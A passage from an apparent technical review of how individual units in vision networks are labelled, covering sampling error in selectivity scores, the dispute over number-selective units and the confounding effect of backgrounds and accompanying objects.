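The margin depends on which score the researcher uses. AUROC, the only score here that the earlier sections have not covered, is the probability that a random picture with the label activates the unit more than a random picture without it. A unit that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. For N pictures, Yan and colleagues derive these margins:

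| Score | Margin for one label, r(δ) | What the margin depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) | All N pictures |
| AUROC | √(ln(2/δ) / (2p(1 − p)N)) | N and the share p of pictures with the label |
| Precision | √(ln(2/δ) / 2A) | The A pictures that activate the unit |
| Recall | √(ln(2/δ) / 2L) | The L pictures with the label |

The margin for intersection over union has the same form as the last two rows and depends on the number of pictures that have the label, activate the unit, or both.

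For 1,000 labels and 95 percent confidence, δ/C is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and ln(2/0.00005) is about 10.6. The margin for accuracy is then about 0.23 with 100 pictures (√(10.6/200)) and about 0.03 with 5,000 (√(10.6/10,000)). Adding labels widens the margin only slowly, because the number of labels enters through a logarithm. With 100 pictures, the margin would be 0.14 for a single label and 0.30 for a million.

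Rare labels require many more pictures. If a label applies to 0.1 percent of 50,000 pictures, the margin for AUROC is √(10.6 / (2 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 50,000)), or about 0.33, so a label with a true AUROC of 0.5 could still measure 0.83 within the guarantee. Only 50 of the pictures have the label, and the other 49,950 do little to narrow the margin. Recall has the same margin because it uses only those 50 pictures. Reducing the margin for recall to 0.05 would take about 2,100 pictures with the label, or about 2.1 million pictures in all.

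Accuracy has the smallest margin, but it failed the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, which showed that it is still a poor score for rare labels.

The theorem also covers only one unit at a time. A guarantee that holds for 2,000 units and 1,000 labels at once requires dividing δ by 2 million instead of 1,000, which raises the margin for accuracy with 100 pictures from 0.23 to 0.30.

### Actual errors are usually smaller

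These are worst-case bounds, so typical errors can be much smaller. The accuracy margin holds for any true accuracy, but if a label's true accuracy is 95 percent, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.04 for one label and 100 pictures, compared with 0.14 from the bound. The union bound is looser still when labels overlap, because it counts errors for "dog" and "retriever" separately even though they tend to occur together. A margin of 0.33 is therefore a weak guarantee, and the measured score may be off by much less.

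Yan and colleagues checked the pattern with simulated units that were active on 5 percent of pictures. They compared a label that applied to 5 percent of pictures with one that applied to 0.1 percent, drew 1,000 random datasets at each size and recorded the 95th percentile of the error. Accuracy had the smallest errors for both labels. For the common label, AUROC had the next smallest, and precision, recall and intersection over union had similar errors. For the rare label, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and intersection over union. The formulas predict this difference because the unit was active on about fifty times as many pictures as the rare label applied to.

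A second simulation also modeled the choice of label. Each simulated unit had 1,000 candidate labels, each of which applied to between 0.01 and 10 percent of pictures. Yan and colleagues picked the label with the highest measured score and calculated how far its true score fell below the highest true score on the list. The shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pictures, so halving it took about four times as many pictures.

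Yan and colleagues could not easily derive a formula for the error in the difference between class means, the score closest to the selectivity index, so they measured it by simulation. This error also shrank at about the 1/√N rate. They also tested the scores on real ImageNet pictures, using output units of the network ResNet-50 and the classes those units predict. Most scores followed the same pattern, but AUROC did considerably better than it had in the simulation. They suggest this is because output units are especially good at separating their own class from the rest. Hidden units are usually less selective, so they may not benefit in the same way.

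Labels can also change as the sample grows. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect, which labels units automatically using a model trained on images and text, on samples of 100 to 50,000 pictures. One unit that ended up as "signage" had been labeled "merchandising" and "slogan" on smaller samples. They present such cases only as examples, but their bootstrap method, which relabels a unit on many resampled datasets, can measure how often labels change.

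### Why samples stay small

Running more pictures through a network is cheap, but paying people to label them for anything beyond the ImageNet classes is not.

In their 2025 crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.06 for a task of 15 pictures, or 0.4 cents per judgement. They used that rate to estimate a cost of $600 for one unit and one label, covering 50,000 pictures. The updated version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a few thousand units would cost about $1 million.

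A small random sample saves money but may contain no examples of the label. If one picture in a thousand shows lizards, 180 random pictures have about an 84 percent chance of containing none, in which case the correlation between the unit and "lizard" cannot be calculated. Sampling informative pictures more often, as the study did, makes this less likely. In the updated version, using 180 pictures and three raters per picture reduced the cost to $2.16 per unit-label pair, or $2,160 for all 1,000 pairs. Random sampling with a majority vote would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy.

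Because raters make mistakes, several people have to judge each picture, which makes small samples harder to avoid. The error rate was 13 percent in the 2025 version, based on a test of five units, and about 23 percent in the 2026 version, based on a test of ten. At 23 percent, a majority vote of three raters is wrong about 13 percent of the time, and a vote of nine is wrong about 3.5 percent of the time. These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because a confusing picture can mislead all of them.

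Even nine raters are not enough for a rare label. If 10 of 10,000 pictures show a lizard, the raters' votes would still produce about 350 false lizard labels. A unit that outputs 5 for every lizard and 1 for everything else has a true index of 0.67, but these labels would give it an index of about 0.05.

Random labelling mistakes tend to hide real preferences, whereas small samples create false ones. With a fixed number of judgements, using more raters per picture makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer pictures for each class mean. For example, 540 judgements can cover 540 pictures once, 180 pictures three times or 60 pictures nine times.

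## A case study of number-selective units

An experiment with few images can also miss real effects, so a unit may wrongly meet a labelling criterion that requires those effects to be absent. This problem is central to a dispute over units that seem to prefer a particular number of objects.

### The original finding

Neuroscientists have found neurons in monkeys that respond most to a certain number of items, even when the monkeys are untrained in judging number. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, asked whether such neurons could be a by-product of ordinary vision. They trained a convolutional network to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, then showed it patterns of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots. The 16 numbers served as the classes. They counted each position in each channel of the last convolutional layer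 as a separate unit, so 768 channels with 49 positions each gave 37,632 units.

More dots usually means more ink, tighter spacing or a wider spread, and a unit might respond to any of these. Nasr and colleagues therefore drew the patterns in three ways, which they called stimulus sets:

- **Standard:** circular dots of about the same size in random places.
- **Equal area and density:** the total area of the dots and the average distance between them stay the same for every number.
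- **Varied shapes:** circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles, with the same outer boundary around the whole group for every number above 4.

They made seven images for each of the 48 combinations of number and stimulus set (called conditions below), or 336 in all, to match the sample size of earlier monkey experiments.

Number-selective units were identified with a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA). For each unit, this test splits the variation in activation into parts due to number, stimulus set and the interaction of the two, plus the remaining variation between images in the same condition. It gives a p-value for each of the first three parts, which is the probability of an effect at least that large if the true effect were zero. A unit counted as number-selective if the effect of number was significant (p < 0.01) and the effects of stimulus set and interaction were not.

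An interaction means that the effect of number differs between stimulus sets. A unit that responds only to the total area of the dots would show one. In the standard set, 30 dots cover about 30 times the area of one dot, so the unit's activation would rise steeply with number, but it would stay flat in the equal-area set. With enough images, the ANOVA would detect this interaction and the unit would fail the test. A unit that prefers corners would instead respond more to the varied shapes at every number, which is an effect of stimulus set.

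Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6 percent) passed. Nasr and colleagues defined a unit's preferred number as the one that produced its highest average activation, which is also how a preferred class is defined. About 31 percent of the passing units preferred a single dot, and 78 percent preferred six dots or fewer.

They then averaged the responses of all units with the same preferred number. The resulting tuning curves peaked at that number and fell away gradually on either side, much like those of monkey neurons. The peak is weak evidence, because grouping units by their highest average produces one even if the units respond at random. The gradual fall is more informative, since random responses would give a spike at the preferred number and a roughly flat line elsewhere.

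Nasr and colleagues also trained a small network to judge, from the selective units alone, whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81 percent of the time on new images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The selective units as a group therefore carried information related to number, but this doesn't show that they carried more of it than the non-selective units.

### More images, fewer selective units

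Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on a network of the same design with between 5 and 100 images per condition. With 20 images, only about 2 percent of units passed, and with 80, none did. They also tested an untrained version of the network, with random weights. On the original 336 images, 12.8 percent of its units passed, more than in the trained network, and averaging those units' responses also produced monkey-like tuning curves. This percentage also fell rapidly as they added images.

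They concluded that the original finding was an artefact of having too few images, and pointed out that the network had about a hundred times as many units as images. That ratio is a poor argument, because testing more units doesn't change the percentage expected to pass by chance.

For comparison, Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, using 9,600 images from the same three stimulus sets. It was 95.6 percent accurate on new images of the same kind. In this network, 68.4 percent of units passed, and about 60 percent still passed with 100 images per condition. But when object size varied 50 percent more in the test images, the percentage that passed fell steadily as the sample grew and reached zero at 100 images per condition.

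### Why chance alone does not explain the results

It is tempting to conclude that the 3,601 units were false positives, which larger samples removed. A short calculation, which neither paper includes, shows that this cannot be the whole story. If a unit responds at random, it has a 1 percent chance of a significant effect of number and a 99 percent chance of avoiding each of the two forbidden effects:

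chance of passing = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098, or about 1 percent

Pure noise should make about 369 of the 37,632 units, or about 1 percent, appear number-selective at every sample size. Sample size does not appear in the formula because the p-value threshold keeps the false-positive rate at 1 percent, whether there are seven images per condition or 700. The expected 1 percent matches neither the 9.6 percent found at seven images nor the zero found at 80.

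The calculation assumes that the three tests are independent, that the ANOVA's false-positive rate is 1 percent, and that "no significant effect" means a p-value above 0.01, as Zhang and Wu describe the criterion. None of these is exactly true. The three tests share the same estimate of the remaining variation, and activations with many zeros can change the false-positive rate. Units that never respond cannot pass, so in a layer with many such units, fewer than 1 percent would pass. Still, only a large departure from these assumptions would turn 1 percent into 9.6 percent at one sample size and zero at another.

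A better explanation is that many units respond to both number and stimulus set. More images make a real effect of number easier to detect, so a unit with that effect will tend to be excluded only when the ANOVA also detects a disqualifying effect, such as one of stimulus set. With seven images per condition, the ANOVA often misses disqualifying effects.

Suppose a unit has a strong preference for a number, but one of the three stimulus sets activates it slightly more than the other two do. The difference is a fifth of the standard deviation between images in the same condition, and there is no interaction. If the activations are normally distributed, the unit's chance of passing changes as follows:

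| Images per condition | Total images | Chance of detecting the effect of stimulus set | Chance that the unit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 14% | 86% |
| 20 | 960 | 52% | 48% |
| 80 | 3,840 | over 99% | under 1% |

The unit is the same in every row. In a layer of such units, a researcher would classify most as selective with little data, but almost none after collecting more.

Zhang and Wu were therefore right that the 9.6 percent depended on a small sample. But the error came mostly from the tests for stimulus set and interaction, where a non-significant result could easily mean that there were too few images. False positives for number could account for at most about 369 of the 3,601 units, or about 10 percent. One reviewer, in the NeurIPS reviews of *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), put the likely share at 1 percent, but that rate applies to the tested units that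 have no preference, not to the units identified as number-selective.

### Number tuning in untrained networks

Zhang and Wu treated the 12.8 percent in an untrained network as proof that the analysis was faulty, but *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result as a discovery. Jang and colleagues shuffled the weights inside each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which destroyed the filters that training had produced but kept the individual weight values. Using three stimulus sets with 1 to 30 dots, they found units tuned to number.

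The same group published a fuller study, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, in 2021, with Kim as first author. According to a summary by KAIST, their university in South Korea, the study concludes that innate abilities can arise in a layered network with random connections, without any learning. A mechanism that needs no experience would help explain how newborn animals can tell quantities apart.

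*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* later described the mechanism they proposed as a weighted sum of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls with number. For example, suppose one unit's activation rises from 0 to 10 as the number of dots goes from 0 to 10, then stays at 10. Another unit's activation stays at 10 up to ten dots, then falls to 0 at twenty. A unit that adds the two outputs 11 for one dot, 20 for ten dots and 10 for twenty, so it appears tuned to ten.

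Nasr and colleagues had argued against such a mechanism in their own network. Activity rose or fell steadily with number in only 0.5 percent of units in the last layer, and in 0.9 and 2.3 percent in the two layers before it. Setting these units to zero changed the tuned units little. But the search for them covered only units that had passed the ANOVA. It therefore excluded any unit whose activity rises with number but also depends on stimulus set, although such a unit could still contribute to tuning in a later unit.

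Effects of number would also be unsurprising in an untrained network, because even random filters respond to edges and adding dots adds edges. In the equal-area set, the total perimeter of 30 dots is about 5.5 times that of a single dot. The added edges could make activations vary with number in all three stimulus sets, even if the network has no general sense of number.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a 2021 paper by Nasr and Nieder, cites the untrained networks as support for the original claim. They take number tuning with and without training as a sign that it comes from mechanisms built into the visual system. This is reasonable if "number tuning" means that activation varies with the number of dots in these patterns, since 12.8 percent is far above the 1 percent expected from noise. The result from the untrained networks also weakens the idea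 that training on objects produced the tuning. But if "number tuning" means a response to number regardless of how the objects look, passing the ANOVA does not establish it in either the untrained networks or the trained one.

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little difference between untrained and trained versions of AlexNet by these standards. Before training, 7.7 percent of units met the criterion. After training, 5.7 percent did, and those units were more sharply tuned. A simple classifier that used the whole layer's activity to decide which of two patterns had more dots was right 84.5 percent of the time with the untrained network and 85.4 percent with the trained one.

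### Judging number with few selective units

The object-recognition network was trained on photographs, which look very different from dot patterns, so its number-selective units may not respond well to dots. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested this idea with computer-generated images of everyday objects such as bottles, milk cartons and doughnuts. They trained networks to recognise the objects, to classify their number, or to do both, and then applied the ANOVA to 16,000 test images.

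| Training task | Units that passed | Share of 37,632 units |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 147 | 0.39% |
| Number | 19 | 0.05% |
| Both | 71 | 0.19% |

The network trained on number had the fewest number-selective units, and they preferred only the largest numbers, mostly 30. Yet when classifying number in new images of familiar objects, the network had an F1 score of 0.64, averaged over the 16 numbers, compared with about 0.06 for random guessing. It did worse on unfamiliar objects but remained well above chance.

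All three counts are below the roughly 369 that random responses would produce. In the number-trained network, 95 percent of units would have to be silent for noise alone to give a count as low as 19. More likely, the large sample allowed the ANOVA to detect disqualifying effects in almost every unit. Brandes and colleagues' image sets differed in object size, and one contained different objects, so a unit had to respond almost identically to very different pictures to pass.

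They conclude that the networks represent number in a pattern of activity across many units. The results fit this conclusion well, but the count of selective units is weak evidence for it because the criterion would also reject a unit that responds mostly to number and slightly to object size. The classifier's success is better evidence that the activity contains information about number.

Brandes and colleagues found that the object-trained network did poorly at number. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, used photorealistic scenes and found that object-trained networks encoded number across different objects and backgrounds, while untrained networks did not. As Brandes and colleagues note, that study used six widely spaced numbers, which are easier to tell apart than 16 closely spaced ones.

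Chapalain and colleagues also tested whether the selective units could identify number in the realistic images. According to Brandes and colleagues, units that had passed the test on dot patterns did no better than chance, and leaving them out improved the accuracy of a classifier that used the remaining units. This is stronger evidence against the label "number detector" than a falling pass rate, because it tests whether the units' responses to number carry over to ordinary pictures.

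Training can also change a network in ways that the count of selective units doesn't show. Cho and colleagues tested whether number and proportion could be separated using pairs of black and white dot patterns, in which the pattern with the larger proportion of white dots had fewer of them. A classifier applied to the untrained network picked the pattern with the larger proportion 49.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 60.6 percent for one applied to the trained network. Training made number and proportion easier to separate, even though it slightly reduced the percentage of number-selective units.

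### Can a non-significant result show invariance?

The criterion treats a non-significant result as evidence that a unit responds to number the same way across all three stimulus sets. But a non-significant result only means that the data are compatible with no effect, and data from a small sample are also compatible with fairly large effects.

Partial eta squared is the variation due to one effect divided by the sum of that variation and the remaining variation between images in the same condition. For the effect of stimulus set to be significant at the 0.01 level, its measured partial eta squared must reach about 3.1 percent with seven images per condition, but only 0.24 percent with 80. A non-significant result therefore puts a limit on the measured partial eta squared that is about 13 times stricter in the larger experiment.

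This makes the criterion unfair at large samples. Hardly any unit in a real network will respond identically to circles and triangles, so with enough images almost every unit will fail. Units can come close to identical responses, as in Zhang and Wu's number-trained network, where about 60 percent passed with 100 images per condition. But that network's training images came from the same three stimulus sets as the test images, which rewarded it for ignoring the differences between them. When object sizes varied more, no units passed at that sample size, yet the network still picked the right number from 16 options 64.2 percent of the time. A count of zero therefore does not show that a network lacks information about number.

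The criterion is too lenient with small samples for the same reason. An experimenter who collects fewer images will miss more effects of stimulus set and may therefore report more number-selective units. Nasr and colleagues chose their sample size to match the monkey experiments, not to find more such units, but as a result their analysis had the same limited ability to detect unwanted effects.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked Zhang and Wu to report eta squared for number, which would show how strongly the units preferred a number. Reporting effect sizes for stimulus set and interaction as well would help even more. If the mean activations of the unit in the table above vary across the 16 numbers with the same standard deviation as its activations to images within a condition, its true partial eta squared is 50 percent for number and 0.9 percent for stimulus set. The unit therefore responds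 mainly to number and very slightly to appearance. These effect sizes are the same at every sample size, but under the ANOVA criterion the unit would usually count as selective with seven images per condition and almost never with 80.

Small samples also inflate measured effect sizes. A unit that responds at random will have an average partial eta squared for number of about 5 percent with seven images per condition and 0.4 percent with 80. Researchers can instead report a corrected measure such as omega squared, which subtracts the amount expected by chance, along with its confidence interval.

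An equivalence test would turn this into a usable criterion. The researcher decides in advance how large an effect of stimulus set or interaction is acceptable, and passes a unit only if the confidence intervals for both effects lie entirely below that limit. With few images, the intervals are wide and most units fail because the evidence is inconclusive. More images narrow the intervals, so units whose responses really are nearly the same across stimulus sets become more likely to pass. The limit is a matter of judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

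## Backgrounds and objects that accompany a class

The experimenters who tested number-selective units drew their own images of dots, so they could vary the dots' area and spacing separately from their number. Photographs do not allow this control over confounds such as the grass under a cow or the water around a duck.

### How grass raises the class mean for cows

Suppose a unit's activation depends on only two things:

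activation = α × object + β × background

Here "object" is 1 if the picture shows a cow and 0 if it doesn't, and "background" is 1 if the picture shows grass and 0 if it doesn't. A cow therefore adds α to the activation, and grass adds β. The average over cow pictures is α + β × P(grass | cow), where P(grass | cow) is the share of cow pictures that contain grass. The average over all other pictures is β × P(grass | other). Subtracting one from the other gives

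gap in class means = α + β × [P(grass | cow) − P(grass | other)]

For a unit that responds only to grass, α is 0 and β is 1. If 70 percent of cow pictures and 10 percent of other pictures contain grass, the gap is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the selectivity index is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Using more pictures only makes the estimate more precise. Going from 100 to 10,000 pictures of each kind cuts the standard error of the gap from about 0.055 to 0.0055.

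The gap does not determine α and β, because many combinations of them produce the same value. A unit with α = 0.6 and β = 0 also has a gap of 0.6, as does one with α = 0.3 and β = 0.5. The effect of the background can also cancel a real response to the object. If α is 0.6 and β is −1, the gap is 0, although adding a cow always raises the activation by 0.6.

The formula works equally well for objects that accompany a class, such as the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

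### Separating the cow from the grass

A researcher who labels the pictures for grass as well as for cows can sort them into four groups, a two-by-two table, and average the unit's activation in each. Here are four invented units, again with grass in 70 percent of cow pictures and 10 percent of the others:

| What activates the unit | Cow on grass | Cow, no grass | Grass, no cow | Neither | Gap in class means |
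|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cows | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cows and grass, half each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only cows on grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

All four units have a higher mean for cows, but their group averages differ. Comparing pictures with and without cows on the same background gives the effect of the cow. For the grass unit, that effect is 0 on both backgrounds. Comparing pictures of the same object with and without grass gives the effect of the grass.

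The last unit does not fit the formula, because a cow adds 1 on grass and nothing elsewhere. With an interaction like this, reporting the cow's effect separately for each background is better than reporting the average effect of 0.5, which would be wrong for both.

Often one of the four groups is nearly empty. Suppose 990 of 1,000 cow pictures show grass and only ten show sand, and the activations in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The average for cows on sand then has a standard error of 0.32. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 100 pictures of cows on sand, which means adding about 9,000 cow pictures from the same source, or 90 chosen because they show cows on sand.

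A statistical model that adjusts for grass can conceal this problem. With so few cows on sand, a model without an interaction estimates the cow's effect almost entirely from grassy pictures and applies the same estimate to sand. If there are no cows on sand at all, a unit that responds to cows looks identical to one that responds only to cows on grass, because their averages match in the other three groups. A unit that responds to grass can still be distinguished from both because it also responds to grass without cows. If the missing group is instead grass without cows, the grass unit looks identical to the cow-on-grass unit. The researcher should state which explanations cannot be distinguished without the missing group, then find photographs to fill it or create them by editing.

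Even a full table accounts only for the background that the researcher thought to label. Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, revisited a well-known case in which a network had learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them. They trained a new network on 40 pictures each of wolves and huskies, making sure that some of the wolves were not in snow. Heatmaps suggested that the new network relied instead on trees and branches, which were common in the wolf pictures.

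### People's judgements of single units

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people whether individual units responded to a class's object or to something around it. They used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. The network had undergone adversarial training, which teaches it to keep its answer when someone makes small, misleading changes to a picture. Earlier work had found that such training makes units easier to interpret.

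They studied 232 ImageNet classes, chosen from those that several networks classified most and least accurately. For each class, they picked the five units with the highest importance:

importance = average activation on images the network assigns to the class × weight from the unit to that class's output

This score includes an average over the class, so a background common in the class can raise it, just as it raises a class mean.

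For each of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit, five crowdworkers decided whether the unit's feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Of the images the network assigned to the class, they saw the five that activated the unit most, along with heatmaps of where the unit was active and versions of the images altered to increase its activation. The altered versions helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires.

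For 160 pairs (14 percent), most workers chose a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi call these features "spurious", meaning that they tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. They found at least one in 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were in this category.

A follow-up by Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-unit pairs (12.6 percent) to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one such pair. One unit appeared to respond to mountains. Workers judged that it responded to the surroundings for the classes "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but to the object itself for mountains, valleys and volcanoes.

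The 12.6 percent is not an error rate for labels based on class means, because the researchers chose units by their importance to a class, and many of those units may have had a higher mean for some other class. They also looked at only five units per class in one adversarially trained network. Still, the results show that units responding to surroundings are common even among those that contribute most to a class.

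Workers had judged each pair from only five images, so the follow-up checked whether their judgements held more widely. It showed workers heatmaps for 15 images drawn from the 260 images in the class that most activated the unit. Most workers agreed that the unit focused on the same feature throughout for 96 percent of the pairs assigned to the object, but only 87 percent of those assigned to the surroundings.

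Singla and Feizi also tested whether ordinary networks relied on these regions by adding noise to them. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 percent of the test images of drakes (male ducks). Noise in the regions picked out by any spurious unit, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in those picked out by any object unit cut it by at most 4.6. This is evidence about the standard network's predictions, not about what activates a unit in the adversarially trained one. The follow-up also found that masks meant for the surroundings sometimes covered much of the object, which would make the surroundings seem more important than they were.

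### Photographs of the surroundings alone

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for real photographs that contained a class's usual surroundings but not its object, comparable to photographs of grass without cows. Bird feeders, for example, were visible in 15 percent of the hummingbird training images.

Neuhaus and colleagues criticise using single units to find spurious features. A layer's 2,048 units are shared among 1,000 classes, so the same unit can matter for several very different ones. The top five units for a class also often respond to similar images. For hummingbirds, the five units that Singla and Feizi's method selects did not reveal the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues instead searched for weighted combinations of units that captured how images within a class differed. Two people checked the candidates, leaving 322 spurious features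 across 233 classes.

They found the photographs by ranking the nine million images in the OpenImages collection by how strongly they activated each combination. Four different networks classified some photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Similarly, graffiti was classified as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala".

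These are real photographs, so an editing artefact cannot explain the mistakes. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only images that had misled several networks, so the collection shows that a feeder can be enough to produce the answer "hummingbird", but not how often an ordinary picture of a feeder does so. Measuring a unit's response to feeders would require feeder pictures chosen without regard to any network's response.

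### Editing the picture

When suitable photographs don't exist, a researcher can edit the ones at hand and record how the unit's activation changes. Every edit adds something of its own that might affect the unit:

| Edit | Question it addresses | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black out the object | Do the surroundings alone activate the unit? | A black shape that reveals the object's size or outline |
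| Fill the gap using a generative model | Do the surroundings alone activate the unit? | Whatever the model expects to find there |
| Move the object to another background | Does the response survive a change of setting? | Rough edges and traces of the old background |
| Cover a patch | Which part of the picture matters? | The edges and colour of the patch |
| Add noise to a region | Does that region matter? | A texture that some networks tolerate better than others |

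In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) applied several of these edits to images from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. To test whether a blacked-out box reveals the object's class, they trained a network only on objects against black backgrounds. It still classified about 23 percent of the background-only images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing, apparently by using the size of the missing area. They did not fill the gap with a generative model, because such a model might learn to put an insect into a missing piece of a flower.

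They controlled for editing artefacts by pasting each object onto two kinds of background. One came from another image of the same class and the other from an image of a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on these nine classes had the following accuracy:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |

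The last two rows give the fairer measure of the background's effect, a difference of 14.3 percentage points, because both sets of edited images contain the marks of cutting and pasting. The 20.7-point difference between the first and last rows may also reflect those marks. Another ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet, had a difference of only 6.0 points between the two edited sets.

The same design works for a single unit, with activation in place of accuracy. Pasting a cow onto a different pasture measures the effect of the editing alone, and pasting it onto a beach adds the effect of the setting. If the activation is 8 in the original image, 7 on the new pasture and 3 on the beach, the editing accounts for about 1 of the 5 points lost and the setting for about 4.

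Blank regions cause particular trouble because they rarely appear in training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), as quoted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), gives the example of a flatworm picture with randomly placed squares removed. The network classified it as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of squares resembled. For vision transformers, which split the picture into separate pieces, the paper recommends leaving out the pieces that cover the unwanted region instead of blanking them. This isn't possible for units in a convolutional network, because its filters need a value in every position.

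Singla and Feizi chose noise over black for a similar reason. But light noise leaves much of a region's content visible, so a unit's activation may barely change even if the unit responds to that region.

Editing the picture itself is safer than changing activations at the matching position inside the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared pairs of pictures that showed the same object but differed in a cue, either the background or an accompanying object. In each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's original position with those from the picture without the cue. In early layers, this removed most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In later layers, it no longer removed the effect, because the cue's influence had spread to other positions. They did not study single units, but their results suggest caution with heatmaps from deep layers, where a unit that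 is active at the cow's position may be responding partly to the grass around it.

### Swapping backgrounds in a comparison with monkey neurons

Backgrounds can also mislead researchers who compare networks with brains. The benchmark Brain-Score rates a network by how well weighted sums of its activations predict recordings from a monkey's visual system. In one of its datasets, monkeys saw 3,200 images, each showing an object from one of eight categories on a random background. A good score on this dataset is supposed to mean that the network and the monkey brain represent objects in similar ways.

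Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested that interpretation on recordings from the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They fitted the weighted sums on one set of images and tested them on 168 image pairs. In the control condition, the network received the same image the monkey saw. In the swap condition, it received an image of the same object from the same angle on a different background. In all four networks, the predictions explained less than half as much of the variation in the recordings in the swap condition as in the control.

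If the recorded neurons had ignored the backgrounds, the swap should have made little difference, because either random background would have disturbed the network's predictions equally. The large fall in the score therefore suggests that both the recordings and the predictions depended on the background. The remaining score may not reflect a shared response to the objects themselves either, since, as Malhotra and Bowers point out, the neurons and the network could both be responding to something else, such as texture.

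Random backgrounds would have kept grass from biasing a class mean. If grass is equally common in every category, the bracket in the formula is 0 and the gap equals α. The backgrounds still affected the prediction score, which depends on differences between individual images. A dataset can therefore be suitable for comparing class averages but not for testing whether two systems respond to the same thing.

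### Can people predict the effect of covering a patch?

Someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict which changes to a picture will affect that unit's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 crowdworkers and units from many layers of the network InceptionV1.

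Most participants first saw nine reference images for a unit. Some saw the photographs that activated it most, and others saw synthetic images generated to activate it strongly. They then saw two copies of another strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other where it reduced the activation least. The task was to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

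| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| None | 60% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Seeing the unit's top photographs improved accuracy by only about 7 points over seeing no reference images. A simple rule that ignored the unit and chose the copy in which the main object was least covered was right 63 percent of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored 73 percent with the photographs, so inattentive crowdworkers are not the main explanation.

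This suggests that looking at a unit's top images may not be enough to check a class-mean label. Nine pictures of cows may make "cow unit" seem obvious without showing whether the unit responds to the head, the legs or the grass. But the results varied widely between units, and people did better when the two patches had very different effects. The patch also had a fixed size and shape, so it could cover several features or only part of the important one. A participant who understood the unit might still have found some choices difficult.

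### When the setting belongs in the label

Backgrounds can be useful evidence for a network, as long as new pictures come from the same kind of source as the training pictures. In the earlier example, grass is seven times as common in cow pictures as in others. If 1 percent of all pictures show cows, the presence of grass raises the probability of a cow to about 6.6 percent. People use context too, as Xiao and colleagues note, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. When these researchers trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it was much more robust to changes of background but less accurate on ordinary images.

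Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick hidden by the glare of its flame. The flame is good evidence that a stick is there, even though it is not part of the stick. Neuhaus and colleagues also accept that context can help, and call a feature harmful only if it can produce the class prediction without the object. By that standard, the feeder is harmful for "hummingbird" because the network predicts that class even when only bees are at the feeder.

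A unit might also encode an object and its setting together. If it responds to cows on grass but not to cows on sand or to empty fields, "cow on grass" describes it accurately. Shortening the label to "cow" is an error because it leads readers to expect a response to cows on a beach. Similarly, a unit that responds to mountains and helps the network recognise an ibex is not necessarily faulty, but its label should be "mountain", because "ibex" would not predict its response to an empty slope.

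## Colour, brightness and other simple image properties

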